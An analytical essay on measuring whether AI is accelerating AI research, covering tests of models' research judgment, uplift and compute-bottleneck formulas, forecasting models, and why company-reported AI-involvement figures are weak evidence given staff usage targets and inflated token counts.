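In a test in political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, judging the choice of question separately from the study design. The newest models designed better studies than Snyder's but mostly failed to pick better questions. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, evaluators in blind comparisons preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For choice of question, none of OpenAI's models reached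 50%, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder.

The models are being compared with one of the best scholars in the field, so a model that won 45% of comparisons would be choosing questions almost as well as that scholar, and might choose better than most researchers. But the models are still much better at designing studies than at choosing questions. The same is true in AI research, where models beat experts at designing experiments for a set problem but fall short of them at judging proposals. Among OpenAI's models, those that produced better designs didn't always choose better questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra chose worse ones than some cheaper models.

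METR found a similar gap in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from public models. METR is known for tracking how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes people. The update added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that depend on judgment.

One of the open-ended tasks was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

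However, models are improving at this work. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would want to use themselves. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

How companies train models may explain part of the gap. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check each answer within seconds. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. Designing experiments for a problem with a clear score is closer to coding in this respect,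 which could be why models are so much better at it than at choosing problems.

### Execution and judgment in Anthropic's system cards

Tests like these use prepared problems. Companies can also examine what their models contribute to real research, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that soon after staff began using the model, some said it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim.

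The contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. Anthropic wrote that some apparent discoveries were "reliable execution of a human-specified approach" (quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*). In those cases the model sped up the engineering, and a person had supplied the research judgment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had reported.

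Anthropic compared what staff claimed with what it found when it looked, but had no comparison group working without AI. The comparison still shows how easily people can credit a model with judgment when it has carried out their plan well. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to test a particular data filter, and two days later it delivers working code, clean results and a usable improvement. The researcher may remember this as the AI's discovery, but without AI the team would have tested the same filter and found the same improvement, perhaps two weeks later.

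Later system cards don't clearly revise this picture. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human engineers at automated AI research and described the model's progress as in line with expectations. It again judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its researchers and engineers. Both assessments cover AI research as a whole, so they don't show whether the models fall short in engineering, in judgment or in both.

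A decision survey could collect this information by asking who first proposed the approach and what the AI system decided on its own. In the filter example, the researcher would answer that a person chose the filter and the AI system chose only how to test it. The company could then credit AI with saving the team nearly two weeks, but not with choosing a better experiment.

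## Calculating how decision quality changes the pace of research

AI can help a company run more experiments, and it can help the company choose better ones. A simple model shows how the two effects combine:

**improvements per month = experiments per month × hit rate**

A company that runs 100 experiments a month with a hit rate of 10% finds 10 improvements a month. In the model, every improvement is equally valuable, which keeps the arithmetic simple but isn't realistic.

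### Three results from the same involvement figure

AI starts to shape 80% of the company's choices of experiment. It also writes much of the code, so the company can run 150 experiments a month. AI shapes the choice of 120 of these, and people choose the other 30 without it. Those 30 still have a hit rate of 10%, so they yield 3 improvements. The number of improvements from the other 120 depends on how good the AI-shaped choices are.

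| Hit rate of AI-shaped choices | Improvements from those choices | Total improvements | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18 | 21 | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 12 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| 4% | 4.8 | 7.8 | 0.78 times |

AI involvement is 80% in every row.

To keep its old pace of 10 improvements, the company needs 7 from the 120 AI-shaped choices, a hit rate of about 5.8%. Because it runs more experiments, it could exceed that pace even if AI chose considerably worse than people do.

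The same calculation works for any company:

**pace = growth in experiments × [1 + involvement × (relative hit rate − 1)]**

The relative hit rate is the hit rate of AI-shaped choices divided by that of people's choices. In the top row, the pace is 1.5 × [1 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 1)] = 2.1. If the two hit rates are equal, the part in square brackets is 1 and AI involvement in choosing has no effect on the pace; otherwise, the effect grows with AI involvement. If AI shaped all 150 choices, the pace would rise from 2.1 to 2.25 times in the top row and fall from 0.78 to 0.6 times in the bottom one.

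The formula resembles one that economists use for research in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) says that how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. An involvement figure measures, at best, only the share of tasks.

A company that puts its own numbers into the model should expect its hit rate to fall as it runs more experiments. Teams usually run their most promising ideas first, so any extra experiments come from further down the list. If the first 100 experiments have a hit rate of 10% and the next 50 have one of 6%, the company finds 13 improvements, not the 15 it would find at a constant 10%. Its overall hit rate drops to 8.7% even though its judgment is no worse.

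AI-shaped improvements may also be smaller. If each were worth half as much as one that people chose, a 15% hit rate would multiply the pace by only 1.2, not 2.1.

### When compute is the limit

The calculation so far assumes the company has enough chips for 150 experiments. If it has enough for just 100, faster coding only lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. AI shapes 80 of the 100 choices, and the other 20, which people make, yield 2 improvements.

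| Hit rate of AI-shaped choices | Total improvements | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14 | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 10 | Unchanged |
| 4% | 5.2 | 0.52 times |

When compute is the limit, the break-even hit rate rises from 5.8% to 10%, the same as people's, because the company can no longer make up for worse choices by running more experiments. AI involvement in choosing experiments then speeds up progress only if it improves the choices. If AI chooses as well as people, the company could raise its involvement figure from 0% to 100% and still find 10 improvements a month.

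Leading companies seem closer to this case than to the first. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews in which AI researchers said the time needed to run experiments would hold back progress even if AI labour were abundant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that working with capable models has produced far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. It adds that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute.

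However, the number of experiments can vary even when compute is fixed. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought AI could get much more out of limited compute by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales, removing subtle bugs and stopping some experiments early.

Suppose each full experiment uses 1 unit of compute, the company has 100 units a month, and 90% of experiments fail. If AI recognises half of the failures and stops them a fifth of the way through, the average experiment uses 0.64 units. The company can then run 156 experiments a month and find 15.6 improvements, up from 10 without early stopping. But if AI also stops a fifth of the experiments that would have succeeded, the company finds only 12.8. Deciding when to stop an experiment is also a research decision, and in this example, doing it badly loses half of the gain from early stopping.

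### Cheap tests and long training runs

The delay caused by a poor choice depends on how long each test takes. If a team runs tests one after another and 10% of them yield an improvement, it needs an average of 10 tests to find one. If worse choices lower that rate to 5%, it needs an average of 20. The 10 extra tests delay the improvement by 10 hours if each test takes an hour, and by 20 weeks if each takes two weeks.

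When tests are quick and use little compute, it is reasonable to let an AI system with mediocre judgment try many things. But if a training run that uses months of compute fails, the company can't simply move on to the next idea, and it has lost the small experiments it could have run instead.

For example, suppose a company has 1,200 units of compute for the year. It uses 900 on small experiments with a hit rate of 10%, and 300, or three months' worth, on one large run. The large run has a 70% chance of success, and success would be worth 60 small improvements. The company can expect the equivalent of 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 132 small improvements.

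The next year, AI raises the hit rate of the small experiments to 12% but leads managers to choose a worse large run, with a 30% chance of success. The expected total is now 108 + 0.3 × 60 = 126. Progress has slowed by about 5%, even though AI made only one decision worse. A company should therefore do the calculation separately for small experiments and large runs, because a hit rate averaged over all of them would hide the mistake.

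### Eight times as much code

Counting code raises the same problem as counting experiments. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day (that is, added 8 times as much finished code to the company's shared codebase) as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warns that the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

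Kwa (2026), in an analysis on METR's website, estimated how much researcher uplift the extra code implies. Kwa used the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to calculate output that depends on more than one input:

**research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)**

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Their other work includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 8 and leaves the other work unchanged, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. If researchers spent half their time coding, β is 0.5 and this factor, the researcher uplift, is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

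Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this value, and the estimated uplift depends heavily on it. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the same 8-fold increase implies an uplift of 1.87, and if they spent 70%, it implies 4.29. Uplift is below 2 whenever coding took less than a third of their time.

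The estimate also leaves out AI's effect on the other work. If AI made researchers 1.3 times as productive at that work too, uplift would be the square root of 8 × 1.3, or about 3.22. But the other work includes deciding what to try, and bad advice could make it less valuable. If AI-influenced decisions halved its value, uplift would be the square root of 8 × 0.5, or 2, even though the count of merged code would still be 8 times the baseline.

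### Whether code can replace other work

The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. It is 0 for things that are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, and high for things that easily replace each other, like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity between code and other work is 1.

Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula that allows any value. The estimate hardly changed.

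| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. For them to have produced 8 times as much code, AI must then have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code replaces other work easily, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two differences nearly cancel out.

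The 8-fold increase also rules out very low elasticities. At an elasticity of 0, researchers could use only as much code as their other work could keep up with, so even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount they wrote. At 0.3, each hour of coding would have to be about 114 times as productive, and researchers would spend 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

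The estimate is stable partly by coincidence, as Kwa points out. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, and 8 is close to that. If Anthropic's code output reached 30 times the baseline, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 with an elasticity of 0.5, and 8.5 with an elasticity of 2. Anyone who repeats the calculation with a later figure will need to know how easily code replaces other work.

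Code also varies in importance, and AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than writing the code for a large training run. Kwa modelled this by assuming that AI makes unimportant code 8 times as fast to write but important code only twice as fast. If unimportant code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66. Much of the 8-fold increase would then be less valuable code.

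### Wordier code, barely useful code and irrational use of time

Kwa gives three plausible reasons why the true uplift could still be below 2.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa estimates that the ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who finished tasks both with and without AI added 1.83 times as many lines per task with it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), but calls this estimate "sketchy". Adjusting for this would reduce the 8-fold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

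Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two, because most of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. Newer models don't seem much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of this growth. Kwa admits, however, that the code could become more bloated as uplift rises if AI writes it so fast that researchers stop reading it.

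Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, like the quickly built dashboard in METR's example. Kwa replies that the general formula already allows for some of this, since each extra piece of code is worth less when there is plenty of it.

Kwa also argues that barely useful code can't be worthless. Suppose AI lets someone produce 25 hours' worth of such code in an hour, and the person chooses to do that instead of writing important code by hand. The 25 hours' worth must then be at least as valuable as one hour of important code, so each hour's worth is at least 4% as valuable. That is a very low minimum, and it holds only if people use their time sensibly.

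All of Kwa's calculations assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most progress, but researchers may write more code just because coding with AI is fun. Kwa accepts that this could distort the figure, and more so as uplift rises, but expects it to be a minor cause of the increase.

These problems can add up. Nate Rush, one of those at METR who disagree with Kwa, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The 8-fold increase would then be closer to 2.7-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be about 1.6. Rush still finds an uplift of 2 plausible, but thinks Kwa has drawn too strong a conclusion from a single metric. He is more worried about whom the average covers. Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the figure can change when different people start or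 stop coding.

After weighing the objections, Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Anthropic has the data to check much of this. For example, it could remove everything unnecessary from samples of old and new code and compare what is left.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

To estimate how much uplift raises the pace of research when compute matters too, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who explains it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

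**pace of AI research = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in experiment compute^0.45**

With an uplift of 2.83 and no extra compute, the pace is 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times what it was. To double the pace of research this way, a company would need an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are rough guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and the reverse as well. An uplift of 2.83 would then multiply the pace by between 1.37 and 2.07.

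The formula also depends implicitly on decision quality. At a company with compute for only 100 experiments a month, a pace of 1.77 means finding 17.7 improvements where it used to find 10. Faster coding alone can't do that, so researchers would have to use the time they save to choose better experiments, design them to use less compute or stop the failures sooner. If their choices and the compute used per experiment stay the same, the company still finds 10 improvements, not the 17.7 the formula predicts.

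Greenblatt's formula covers only research. AI also improves because companies use more compute for their main training runs, and Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to this and two-thirds to better algorithms. The overall speed-up is then 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5. Under these assumptions, 8 times as much code means 2.83 times the research output per person, 1.77 times the pace of research and 1.5 times the pace of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier estimate from 2026, has an even larger gap: a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

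The conversion matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, which depends on a doubling of overall progress. A doubling requires an uplift of about 5.3 with Greenblatt's main exponents, and between 3.7 and 21 with his alternatives. Greenblatt thinks the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put it at around 8. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times its current uplift. Its staff had estimated current uplift at 4 in a survey, which implies that a doubling would require about 40. Greenblatt is very sceptical that a real uplift of 40 would only double progress, and suspects that the survey mostly captured general impressions.

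Cotra did the conversion in reverse, from pace to uplift, in November 2026, after METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra reasoned that because training compute also drives progress, algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, uplift is the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour, and Cotra suggests the uplift may now be about 10. Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, and Cotra describes the result as very uncertain.

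Growth in compute can also speed up research. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies the inputs to research by about 1.6 a year even with no help from AI. If a company had 8 times as much compute in two years and an uplift of 3.5, its research would be about 5.1 times as fast, but AI labour would account for only a doubling.

Researchers disagree most about what happens when uplift becomes very large. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of compute could eventually stop any acceleration from software alone, and points to American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* responds that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than it replaces capital in other industries.

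The dispute makes little difference at today's uplift. With Greenblatt's weights and an elasticity of 0.7, an uplift of 2.83 raises the pace of research 1.68-fold instead of 1.77-fold. But with an uplift of 100, the pace would be 4.7 times as fast instead of 12.6, and no amount of labour could raise it beyond about 7.4 times. Present-day data are therefore of little help in determining how fast research would become if AI did nearly all of the work.

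### Research judgment in forecasting models

Some forecasting models leave out research judgment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, both because compute may be the main bottleneck and to keep the model simple. In that model, two companies with equally good algorithms and the same compute improve equally fast, even if one chooses its experiments at random.

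The AI Futures Project made the opposite simplification in its earlier forecasts, which counted labour but not experiment compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) corrected this, which pushed back the expected date of fully automated coding by about a year. The new model also tracks research judgment, or "taste", measured by how much value a project gets from each experiment. This is close to a hit rate that also counts the size of each improvement.

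In the model, better coding lets a project run experiments faster, but this helps less as compute becomes scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep speeding up research even when compute is scarce. The forecasters therefore expect taste to drive most of any runaway acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI.

To judge whether that could happen through taste alone, they combine three estimates: how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With their middle estimates, AI's effect on the speed of research keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If one took 10 months, the next would take 12. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

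Most of the difference between this model and the group's more aggressive earlier one comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters had no direct measurements of this for the December 2025 version, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved from typical to top human performance on various other measures. Newer tests of AI's research choices, such as Jaffe and Sherburn's, measure taste more directly, although they leave out the choice of research direction.

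Davidson and Houlden's model of the same process focuses on how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance, and expresses gains as extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures forecasters consider the quality of taste a much more natural unit. A thousand extra researchers with the same mistaken idea about what to try next would be little help to a company that can run only 100 experiments.

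Some older models start from the percentage of research tasks that AI can automate, meaning tasks it can do in place of a person. A survey of how many decisions AI contributed to doesn't measure this. A forecaster who entered 90% because AI had contributed to 90% of decisions would be assuming that AI could have made all of those decisions itself, and well enough to keep research going.

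## When an involvement figure is evidence of acceleration

A report that AI contributed to 90% of a company's major research decisions is usually weak evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a company would report such a figure even if AI weren't speeding it up.

### How far a high figure should move an estimate

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is speeding up a company's progress. If it is, the reader puts the probability that the company reports high AI involvement at 90%. If it isn't, the reader still puts that probability at 60%, because AI is cheap, popular and useful for drafting memos. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

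In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, AI is speeding up progress at 300, and 270 of those report high involvement. AI isn't speeding up progress at the other 700, but 420 of them also report high involvement. Of the 690 companies that report high involvement, 270 are accelerating. A high figure therefore raises the reader's estimate that a company is accelerating from 30% to about 39%.

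The company then runs a blind test, and AI's choices beat the researchers'. The reader thinks this result has an 80% chance of occurring if the acceleration is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. A company could pass without accelerating if, say, it tested only minor choices. Of the 270 accelerating companies, 216 would pass, along with 126 of the 420 others. The estimated probability that the company is accelerating rises to 216 out of 342, or about 63%.

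The same calculation works for any piece of evidence:

**odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if acceleration is real ÷ its probability if not)**

A high involvement figure multiplies the odds of acceleration by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and the blind test multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. With these numbers, a low involvement figure would be more informative than a high one. Only 30 of the 310 companies with low figures are accelerating, so a low figure would cut the estimate from 30% to about 10%.

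Multiplying the two results assumes they are independent, so that among non-accelerating companies, those with high involvement are no more likely to pass the test than those with low involvement, and likewise among accelerating companies. But managers who are keen on AI might push staff to use it and also publish only the tests that AI wins. If that raised a non-accelerating company's probability of publishing a win from 30% to 60%, the final estimate would fall from 63% to 46%.

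### The argument from adoption

The best reason to take involvement figures more seriously is that the people using AI have a lot to lose. Researchers at leading AI companies are highly skilled, and they compete with each other for compute and with rival companies to build the best model. If AI's advice kept making their experiments worse, they would presumably notice and stop asking for it. On this view, few companies would have high involvement without some benefit. If only 20% of non-accelerating companies reported a high figure, instead of 60%, the same figure would raise the estimate from 30% to 66%.

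The argument assumes that researchers can tell when AI is making their decisions worse. But reliably detecting a fall in the hit rate from 10% to 6% would take more than 1,400 small experiments, so a researcher who runs 50 a year won't notice it, and a handful of large training runs provides even less evidence. Competition between companies may not expose the problem either, because a company whose compute is growing quickly can release better models every year while choosing slightly worse experiments, and its rivals may be choosing worse experiments too.

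Researchers might also keep using AI because it costs less than people. Say a researcher's analysis of a proposal costs $5,000 in staff time and an AI system's costs $100. A company that switches to AI for 100 proposals saves $490,000. If the share of proposals that lead to improvements drops from 10% to 9%, the company finds 9 improvements instead of 10. The switch still makes financial sense if an improvement is worth less than $490,000, but it speeds up the company's progress only if the company spends enough of the savings on more research.

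Sometimes a company wants its engineers to use its AI for reasons other than speed. *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, by Mann, reports that Meta asked thousands of engineers to use its own coding agent, MetaCode, in their daily work to improve Meta's models. Meta could have good reason to ask for this even if its engineers worked faster with a rival's agent.

Fashion also affects how much AI people use. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of AI tokens. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, notes that Huang didn't explain why the right proportion was half. Nvidia also profits when people use more AI. The Meta dashboard ranked staff by token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend".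 OpenAI and Microsoft have staff leaderboards too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that some of the top 20 places on Microsoft's went to vice-presidents, who often spend most of the day in meetings and rarely write code.

### Managers who grade staff on AI use

The argument from adoption is weakest where staff have to use AI to please their managers, and in 2026 several large technology companies made AI use part of the job. Google began counting AI use in software engineers' performance reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Barth (2026). Meta now grades employees on how well they use AI (Abdullahi, 2026). People Matters, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports that Meta's Scalable Machine Learning division, which builds AI infrastructure, set targets of 50% to 80% for AI-assisted coding.

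Staff can feel the same pressure without a formal rule. Amazon employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays that Amazon had told staff their token counts wouldn't affect their reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. A Microsoft engineer admitted to The Pragmatic Engineer that they had inflated their token use for fear of being seen to use too little.

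None of these reports describes a target for AI involvement in research decisions. But people whose managers grade them on AI use may also have to fill in a survey about their decisions, and they can easily ask an AI system for a memo about a choice they have already made. The survey would then count that decision as involving AI.

The best evidence on the effects of usage targets comes from a large medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's requirement that about 5,000 employees send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. Among those who used the assistant, 95% sent no more than 220 queries, and activity surged as the monthly deadline approached. The researchers read the queries and found that 31% were exact repeats or had nothing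 to do with work.

Three months later, headquarters halved the target to 100. Some branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under both targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. The number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 sales staff whose results the company tracked individually.

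A company that tracked only the number of queries would have concluded that AI was contributing much less. The branches weren't chosen at random, although sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the switch. Looking up product information for a hospital visit is also very different from planning a training run, so the 31% can't be applied to an AI company. One clear benefit of the target was that about 40% of employees used the assistant for the first time in the two months after it took effect.

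Some employers are reconsidering whether to push staff to use AI more. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributes this to rising costs. The cybersecurity company Mimecast says it rewards employees for the value they create, not for how much they use AI or how much time it saves. Yet its managers receive regular reports on each employee's AI use, and *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) quotes a Mimecast executive who expects employees without an "AI-native mindset" to drift towards poor reviews. In November 2026, some workplaces still required a set number of tokens or hours on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). The same month, *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale,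 2026) reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them.

Targets for AI involvement weaken the evidence by making high figures common whether or not research is accelerating. If targets raised the probability of a high figure without acceleration from 60% to 85%, seeing a high figure would raise the reader's estimate of the probability of acceleration from 30% to only 31%.

### When adoption is good evidence

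Adoption is better evidence of decision quality when people see the results quickly, suffer the consequences of bad choices and are free to ignore the AI. A team that picks a dozen small experiments a day from a fixed compute budget, with no target for AI use, meets these conditions. If it keeps using AI's suggestions after testing them against its own for a few months, that is decent evidence that they help. The same team's use of AI to plan the company's one flagship run of the year is much weaker evidence, because the team has had almost no chance to learn whether the advice is good.

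Uneven use is also a good sign. A team that takes AI's advice on data mixes but has gone back to choosing its own research questions has probably found AI more useful for the first. If a company reports 90% involvement for every type of decision, readers can't tell whether its teams have made such comparisons. The company could publish how many teams tried AI for each type of decision and then stopped.

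Even then, adoption shows only that AI is worth using. A team might keep an AI system that makes no better decisions than its researchers because it saves them some tedious reading. If the researchers used that time to work shorter hours, the company would not progress any faster.

### Errors in both directions

An involvement figure can suggest too much acceleration or too little.

| Reported AI involvement | What is happening | Effect on the pace of progress |
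|---|---|---|
| 90% | AI shapes most choices of experiment and chooses worse than people | Progress may slow down |
| 90% | AI settles minor details, while people allocate 95% of the compute | AI's part in decisions has little effect |
| 5% | People make the decisions, while AI writes the code and runs the experiments | Progress may speed up a lot |
| 30% | AI shaped 60% of decisions, but half of those went unreported | The effect may be larger than the figure suggests |

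Poor decisions can even raise the involvement figure. Suppose a company makes 10 major decisions, 8 of them with AI. Two of the training runs that AI recommended go wrong, and each leads to 5 more decisions about what to repair, what to cancel and whether to try again. If AI helps with all 10 of those, its involvement rises from 80% to 90% (18 of 20 decisions).

The opposite error is to rule out acceleration at a company because people still make its decisions. AI can speed up such a company just by letting it run more experiments. A reader who thinks this is common should expect fewer accelerating companies to report high involvement. If the reader expects 70% of them to do so instead of 90%, a high figure would raise the estimated probability of acceleration only from 30% to 33%, and a low one would lower it only to 24%.

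Researchers also have reasons to leave AI out of their reports. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time when the employee hadn't used AI and 24% when the employee had, regardless of the work's quality. A researcher who wants approval for a training run might therefore not mention that the analysis came from AI. Some omissions are unintentional. Chan and colleagues point out that gains from automating a task can go unreported once researchers no longer think of the task as part of their job. If an AI system has spent the past year deciding which crashed jobs to restart, researchers may not think to mention it.

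Both pressures can act on the same person. An engineer whose manager rewards AI use but distrusts AI-written analysis has a reason to run up a large token count and then claim to have made the final judgment themselves. The company's usage logs would then overstate AI's contribution, while its decision survey would understate it.

A change in how openly staff report AI use can also look like a change in automation. If AI shapes 60% of decisions in each of two years, but staff hide its role in half of those decisions in the first year and a tenth in the second, reported involvement rises from 30% to 54% while actual involvement stays the same.

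### When AI moves into harder decisions

As AI improves, companies tend to give it harder decisions, which can make its record look worse. For example, a company might make 200 decisions a year. Half are routine, such as choosing the settings for a small experiment, and half are about which research direction to pursue. Reviewers judge whether each was good.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | 50% | 100% |
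| Routine decisions that AI shaped | 90, of which 80% were good | 100, of which 85% were good |
| Direction decisions that AI shaped | 10, of which 40% were good | 100, of which 50% were good |
| All decisions that AI shaped | 76% good | 67.5% good |

AI got better at both types of decision, but its average fell from 76% to 67.5% because direction decisions went from a tenth of its work to half. The company can correct for this by applying the first year's mix to the second year's results: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%. On the same mix of decisions, AI improved by 5.5 percentage points.

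The improvement still didn't help the company. Suppose people working without AI make good choices in 70% of routine decisions and 60% of direction decisions. In the first year, people handled 10 routine decisions and 90 direction decisions, and got 61 right. Adding AI's 76 gives 137 good decisions. In the second year, when AI shaped every decision, the total was 135. If the company had used AI for all the routine decisions and left the direction decisions to people, it would have made 145 good decisions.

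In the first year, people were left with nearly all the hard decisions, and on those they did better than AI by 20 percentage points. But across all decisions, 76% of AI-shaped ones were good, compared with 61% of people's. These averages made AI seem well ahead, which would have encouraged the mistake.

The mix of decisions can also make AI look better than it is. If a company restricts AI to routine decisions after a bad experience, the average quality of AI's decisions will go up even if the system hasn't changed.

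### Questions to ask about an involvement figure

A percentage on its own should move a reader's estimate by a few points at most. The answers to these questions could move it much further:

1. Which decisions does the figure cover, and how much of the company's compute did they commit?
2. Do managers grade staff on AI use or set targets for it, and can a team ignore AI without a penalty?
3. For which types of decision have teams tried AI and gone back to choosing for themselves?
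4. Has anyone compared AI's choices with people's without knowing which were which, and did the company publish every such comparison or only the favourable ones?
5. Since the last figure, has the company changed its definition of involvement or the mix of decisions it gives to AI, and have staff become more willing to admit using it?
6. Did the pace of progress itself change, and could extra chips or new staff explain it?

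## What the company figures of 2026 support

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed figures in 2026 on how AI is changing their own research. Google DeepMind concluded that its research hadn't sped up significantly overall. OpenAI reported that its agents were doing far more work and succeeding more often. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The three results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

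### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's code, yet the company's capability index has risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

"End-to-end" means the whole process, from an idea to a better model. If writing code takes 10 days of a 40-day project and AI halves the coding time, the project takes 35 days. That 14% gain in speed would be hard to see on a capability index, even if AI were writing nearly all the code.

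A steady line is also consistent with AI contributing to research. If ideas are getting harder to find, Google DeepMind's pace might have dropped from 10 points a year to 8 without AI. AI would then be making research 25% faster, even though the pace stayed at 10 points a year.

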